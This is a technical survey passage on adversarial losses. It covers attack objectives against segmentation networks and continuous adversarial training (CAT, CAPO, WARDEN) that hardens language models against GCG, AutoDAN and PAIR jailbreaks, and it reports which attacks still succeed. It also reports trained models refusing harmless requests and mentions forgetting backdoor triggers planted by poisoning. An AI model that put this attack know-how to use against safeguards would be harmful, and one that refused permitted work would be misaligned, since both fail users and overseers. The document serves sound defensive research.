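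For adversarial training, Mao and colleagues add a smooth term to a comp-sum loss, prove that the resulting "smooth adversarial comp-sum losses" also have $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds, and train networks on a regularised version. They report that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), these networks were more accurate than TRADES-trained networks under attack and substantially more accurate without an attack. Gains on both measures are more informative than a gain on one, because changing the weight in TRADES can raise one at the expense of the other. The experiments don't test the theory, because a bound can hold without explaining why one training method beat another, and nobody knows how close a trained deep network is to the best one in its set.

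Most of the adversarial theory also covers only two classes. Frank left adversarial consistency with more classes as an open problem in 2024. This is a serious gap for image classification, because having more classes adds a problem for cross-entropy, whose highest value in a perturbation set may then be at a correctly classified point.

### From the theorems to a trained network

The consistency results all concern the average loss over the true data distribution, but a developer has only a sample. An adversarially consistent loss does not protect against robust overfitting, since a network can reach the lowest possible worst-case loss on the sample without coming close to the lowest possible on the distribution. Frank notes that no one has studied how the adversarial bounds interact with the number of examples needed to estimate the worst-case loss.

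The theorems also assume an exact maximum over each perturbation set, whereas PGD gives only a lower bound on it. This bound can be far too low on a network with masked gradients, so combining a consistent loss with a weak attack gives no guarantee about the robust error.

Finally, consistency describes what happens if training approaches the minimum, but gradient descent on a deep network may settle elsewhere. Even with a convex $\phi$, the worst-case loss is generally not convex in the network's parameters, because the score depends on them in a complicated way. Non-convex losses such as the ramp can also prevent training from starting. If a network initially misclassifies some point in every input's perturbation set, its worst-case ramp loss is 1 on every input and, unless some margin is exactly zero, its gradient is zero. Cross-entropy still has a slope of at least one half in magnitude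 at each of these inputs.

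## Losses summed over many predictions: segmentation and text

The consistency theorems, like most of the experiments so far, concern models that make one prediction per input. An image segmentation model makes one for every pixel, labelling it as road, car or sky, for example, and a language model makes one for every token (a word or part of a word) in its reply. The usual loss for these models is the sum or average of the cross-entropies of all the predictions, and it can rise a lot without any additional errors.

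### Four pixels

A segmentation attacker chooses one perturbation for the whole image to make the model misclassify as many pixels as possible. Suppose an image has four pixels and two classes, and the model gives the true classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so the last pixel is already misclassified. The perturbation budget allows either change A, which further lowers the last pixel's true-class probability, or change B, which makes the model misclassify the two pixels at 0.6.

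| | True-class probabilities | Wrong pixels | Sum of cross-entropies | Sum of margin losses | Sum of Jensen–Shannon divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 1 | 3.430 | −0.811 | 0.889 |
| Change A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.01 | 1 | 5.732 | 1.587 | 1.029 |
| Change B | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 3 | 4.241 | 0.811 | 1.110 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and gains nothing. The margin loss doesn't help because it is also unbounded, so one badly misclassified pixel can outweigh several pixels near the decision boundary in the sum.

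The gradient has the same bias. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a pixel's true-class logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the true class's probability, so the four pixels start with weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The pixel that is already wrong has half of the total weight. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tracked the correct and wrong pixels' parts of the sum during attacks on trained networks and found that the wrong pixels' part dominated.

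### Taking weight off the wrong pixels

The simplest remedy is masked cross-entropy, which drops every misclassified pixel from the sum. *Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) proposed it for attacks with a fixed budget. The masked sum can fall when an attack succeeds. In the example, change B lowers it from 1.127 to 0.105 because the two flipped pixels are no longer counted. An attack that used this sum to measure progress would reject successful changes, so Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when they compute the gradient. Another risk is that a misclassified pixel may flip back to the correct class once it no longer contributes to the gradient.

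SegPGD, the attack by Gu and colleagues, tries to avoid this by bringing the wrong pixels back gradually. At step $t$ of $T$ it maximises a balanced cross-entropy:

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{correct}} \text{CE}_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong}} \text{CE}_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels. The first step ignores wrong pixels. Halfway through, they have about a third of the weight of correct ones, and by the end the two are nearly equal.

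Croce and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the label. To compute it, take the average of the two distributions, find the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and take the mean of the two results. If the label is certain, this depends only on $p$:

$$\text{JS}(p) = \ln 2 - \tfrac12(1+p)\ln(1+p) + \tfrac12\,p\ln p$$

The loss is zero at $p=1$ and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.693. In the example, the wrong pixel can therefore add at most 0.168 to the sum, while flipping the two doubtful pixels adds 0.221, so B raises the sum more than A however far A goes. The wrong pixel's share of the gradient weight falls from 29% at the start to 8% after change A, whereas with cross-entropy it would rise from 50% to 52%.

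### How far measured accuracy fell

Croce and colleagues compared the objectives on an adversarially trained network for Pascal VOC, a photo dataset with 20 object classes and a background class. Each attack used 100 steps of APGD, so only the loss differed. The network labels 92.7% of pixels correctly without an attack. The last column shows results for the most damaging of six losses on each image.

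| Budget | Cross-entropy | Balanced | Jensen–Shannon | Masked | Worst of six losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.9% | 88.7% | 88.4% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| 8/255 | 78.9% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| 12/255 | 59.9% | 43.3% | 45.1% | 38.8% | 31.9% |
| 16/255 | 41.5% | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% | 6.4% |

At a budget of 4/255 the choice of loss hardly matters, presumably because few pixels are misclassified and so little of the attack's effort goes to them. At 12/255, replacing plain cross-entropy with the masked version lowers measured accuracy by 21 points. The choice also matters on an ordinary network at much smaller budgets. At 1/255, accuracy was 21.2% under cross-entropy, 9.1% under Jensen–Shannon and 7.9% under masked cross-entropy.

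In this comparison, ignoring misclassified pixels throughout the attack worked better than Gu and colleagues' balanced loss at the two largest budgets, although Gu and colleagues had reported that it works badly. Croce and colleagues suggest that large perturbations push misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely return, whereas at small budgets these pixels stay near the boundary and the loss still needs to account for them.

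The worst case over losses is well below the result for any single loss, so the losses succeed on different images. Croce and colleagues therefore built an ensemble, SEA, modeled on AutoAttack. Each run starts with twice the permitted budget and reduces it to the permitted level, which worked better than adding steps or restarts.

The best loss also depends on the measure of damage. Segmentation researchers often report mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divide the number of pixels that both the prediction and the truth assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then average over classes. In a later version of the SEA experiments, at 8/255, masked cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 74.0%, compared with 77.5% for a balanced variant of it, but the balanced variant reduced mIoU further, to 38.4% compared with 40.6%.

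### Follow-ups and a counterexample

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, put the weighting under the control of one number, $q$:

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

This is the comp-sum family from the previous section with $\tau = 2-q$, used here for an attack. It multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p^{1-q}$. With $q=0$ the attack concentrates on pixels with $p$ near 0.5, and with $q=-3$ on pixels with $p$ near 0.8, while $q \to 1$ recovers cross-entropy. No fixed $q$ was best across data sets, networks and budgets, so the attack starts with a negative $q$ and raises it towards 1. With the same optimiser and 300 steps for every loss, this attack had the best average rank against plain, balanced and masked cross-entropy, Jensen–Shannon and a cosine-weighted loss. Average rank doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

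*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite order. Its attack starts with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and spreads to more confident ones. Both papers report beating SegPGD, so the order may matter less than either suggests. The erosion attack's confidence threshold reaches 0.98 by the third step, after which its loss is close to masked cross-entropy with extra weight on foreground objects.

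Some evidence also supports including plain cross-entropy in the ensemble. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained models. On one Cityscapes (street scene) model, the strongest single attack was plain cross-entropy with the Adam optimiser. It reduced image-averaged mIoU to 23.1%, compared with 25.1% for Jensen–Shannon and 26.2% for masked cross-entropy, both with APGD. Because the optimisers differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, but a better search can evidently make up for a poor objective.

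### Training segmentation models

Gu and colleagues also used SegPGD to generate training images, leaving half of each batch unaltered. With seven attack steps on Pascal VOC, this raised one network's mIoU under 100-step PGD from 17.0% to 19.2%. Halmosi and colleagues retrained such models because the originals were not public. Their ten attacks reduced every model's mIoU to almost zero.

When Halmosi and colleagues altered every training image instead, the choice of training attack clearly mattered. On Cityscapes, one network kept 51.5% pixel accuracy after PGD training and 69.8% after SegPGD training. On Pascal VOC, the same architecture kept 39.3% and 46.2%, respectively. However, the training lowered accuracy on unaltered Pascal VOC images considerably, from 91.9% to about 79%.

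These results make the gains reported by Song and colleagues hard to trust. They trained on a mixture of clean and altered images and tested with at most 20 PGD steps. One model's mIoU fell from 39.9% after ten steps to 26.6% after twenty, so the attack was still far from converging. Ordinary PGD training reached 25.1% in the same test.

Defenders may gain more from a good starting point than from a new loss. Croce and colleagues trained networks with plain cross-entropy and a two-step attack for 50 passes through the data. The network that started from an ordinary image classifier kept 2.6% accuracy at 4/255, while the one that started from an adversarially trained classifier kept 86.7%.

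Attacks on their networks still erase small objects while large ones survive, which pixel averages conceal. Halmosi and colleagues measured one network's mIoU under attack as 32.8% when they pooled each class over all images, but 13.2% when they scored each image separately. A loss averaged over pixels encourages this imbalance, because an object covering 10,000 pixels counts a hundred times as much as one covering 100.

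### The loss of a reply

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole reply $y$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its loss is a sum:

$$-\ln p(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

As with pixels, one very improbable token can dominate the sum. But there is a further problem. Every pixel has one correct label, whereas a prompt has countless acceptable replies and countless unacceptable ones. An evaluator wants to know how often the model replies unsafely, which is a total over the whole set $U$ of unsafe replies:

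$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x) = \sum_{y \in U} p(y\mid x)$$

Suppose one particular unsafe reply has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The reply's summed loss is 13.9 and its probability is about one in a million, even if the model replies unsafely 30% of the time. Training could double that loss, making this reply a million times rarer, and leave the overall rate of unsafe replies practically unchanged.

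The probability of one unsafe reply is therefore only a lower bound on the total probability of unsafe replies, so a low value is little evidence that the model is safe. A high value shows a problem unless the fixed text is just the opening of a reply, in which case the model may still go on to decline. Evaluators usually generate complete replies and have a classifier or a person judge them, but these judgments can also be wrong. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports several unsafe answers that the classifier had marked as safe.

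### Towards, away and useful

Adversarial training for language models nevertheless needs a differentiable loss, and the likelihoods of fixed replies provide one. Xhonneux and colleagues apply the perturbation to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Embeddings vary continuously, so gradients work on them as they do on pixels. For each harmful request $x$ in the training data, there is a safe reply $y$ and an unsafe reply $\hat y$. The procedure finds a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings that makes $\hat y$ more likely, then updates the model to lower

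$$-\alpha_t \ln p(y\mid x+\delta)\; +\; \alpha_a \ln p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\; -\; \alpha_u \ln p(y_u\mid x_u)$$

- The **toward** term raises the probability of the safe reply, which is always the same short refusal.
- The **away** term lowers the probability of the unsafe reply.
- The **utility** term is ordinary cross-entropy on an unaltered, harmless conversation $(x_u, y_u)$. Without it, the model could satisfy the other two by refusing everything.

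Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. The weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and training uses seven harmless conversations for each harmful request. The attacker and defender share only the away term, so unlike ordinary adversarial training, this is not a zero-sum game. The perturbation that most favours $\hat y$ need not be the one that most suppresses $y$. They considered computing a separate perturbation for the toward term but left it for later because of the extra computation.

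The away term has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it by making one already unlikely reply even less likely. This is the four-pixel problem from the defender's side. Models trained this way tended to stop answering harmless requests. The remedy is a cutoff on the reply's log-likelihood, below which further reductions barely change the loss. For most models, the cutoff was −5 (a probability of 0.7%).

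An earlier method, R2D2, bounds the term differently by minimising $-\ln(1-p(\hat y\mid x+\delta))$, but Xhonneux and colleagues could not find settings that made it both robust and useful. If $p$ is the probability of the whole reply, a likely reason is that $p$ is already close to zero, where this function is almost flat.

A variant called CAPO needs no harmless conversations. It measures both replies against the original model $p_0$ and minimises

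$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \ln\frac{p(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)} - \ln\frac{p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ the target for $h$ is 2, so training should multiply the odds of the safe reply over the unsafe one by about 7.4. The loss rises again if $h$ exceeds the target, which discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

### Gains and costs

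As with images, the measured robustness of a language model depends on the attack objective. Xhonneux and colleagues used three automated text attacks on 40 harmful requests. The table gives the share of these requests on which each attack succeeded, the model's MT-Bench conversation score out of ten, and the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
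|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
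| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

Training on perturbed embeddings clearly made models more robust to attacks that change text, even though replacing a word can move an embedding much further than the training budget allows. The improvement was uneven, however. PAIR still succeeded on most requests to the Mistral model and on as many requests to Phi-3-Mini after CAT as before.

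The row for Phi-3-Mini with CAPO shows no successful attacks, but a different attack in the same paper succeeded on 17.5% of requests. Zero successes in 40 requests is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and stronger attacks could raise that rate.

These gains depended on the perturbation. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss but no perturbation, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, down on one model and up on the other. One-step perturbations worked about as well as ten-step ones against GCG, the only attack they tried in that test. Image networks trained on one-step attacks also looked robust until researchers tested them with PGD, so the one-step result needs to be tested against other attacks.

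Perturbing embeddings also takes little compute. R2D2, which alters text during training, needed about 166 million passes through the model, compared with 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, which both perturb embeddings.

How much usefulness a model loses depends on how one measures it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the models in the table trained with CAT or CAPO lost between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points. Their conversation scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 out of ten, a much larger loss relative to the scale. The discrepancy is clearest for R2D2, whose model scored 61.7% on MMLU, above the original Zephyr's 60.3%, but refused more than half of the harmless requests. Benchmarks like MMLU are usually run without the chat format that users get. Some, such as the science test ARC, only compare the likelihoods of fixed answers, so a model can score well on a question it would refuse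 to discuss.

The refusals also depended on style. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, and models learned to refuse harmless commands while answering the same requests phrased politely.

### Internal activations and newer losses

Developers can also perturb the model's activations, the values its hidden layers compute. Xhonneux and colleagues describe one such method, latent adversarial training by Casper and colleagues. It uses the ordinary min-max objective and doesn't target a particular unsafe reply. In some cases it made models more likely to forget triggers planted by poisoned training data.

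Two papers from 2026 extend CAT. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* adds a term that regularises the embeddings. It reports more robustness at equal usefulness, and more usefulness at equal robustness. However, varying the term's weight between 0 and 1 barely changed the results, which leaves some doubt about whether the term produces the improvement.

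*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces WARDEN, which minimises the highest weighted average loss over all weightings of the training examples within a set divergence of equal weights. If the divergence is Kullback–Leibler, an example with loss $\ell$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ depends on the divergence limit. At $\tau = 1$, an example with a loss of 2 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 1. A defender has reason to put more weight on high-loss examples because the model still needs to learn them, whereas a segmentation attacker wants to put less weight on the highest-loss pixels because they are already misclassified.

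WARDEN substantially lowered attack success rates on several models. It required about as much computation as CAT and CAPO and reduced the models' usefulness by a similar amount. Like WARDEN, GAIRAT reweighted training examples, but its advantage on images disappeared when testers rescaled the logits. WARDEN's gains would therefore be more convincing if they held up against attacks with several different objectives.
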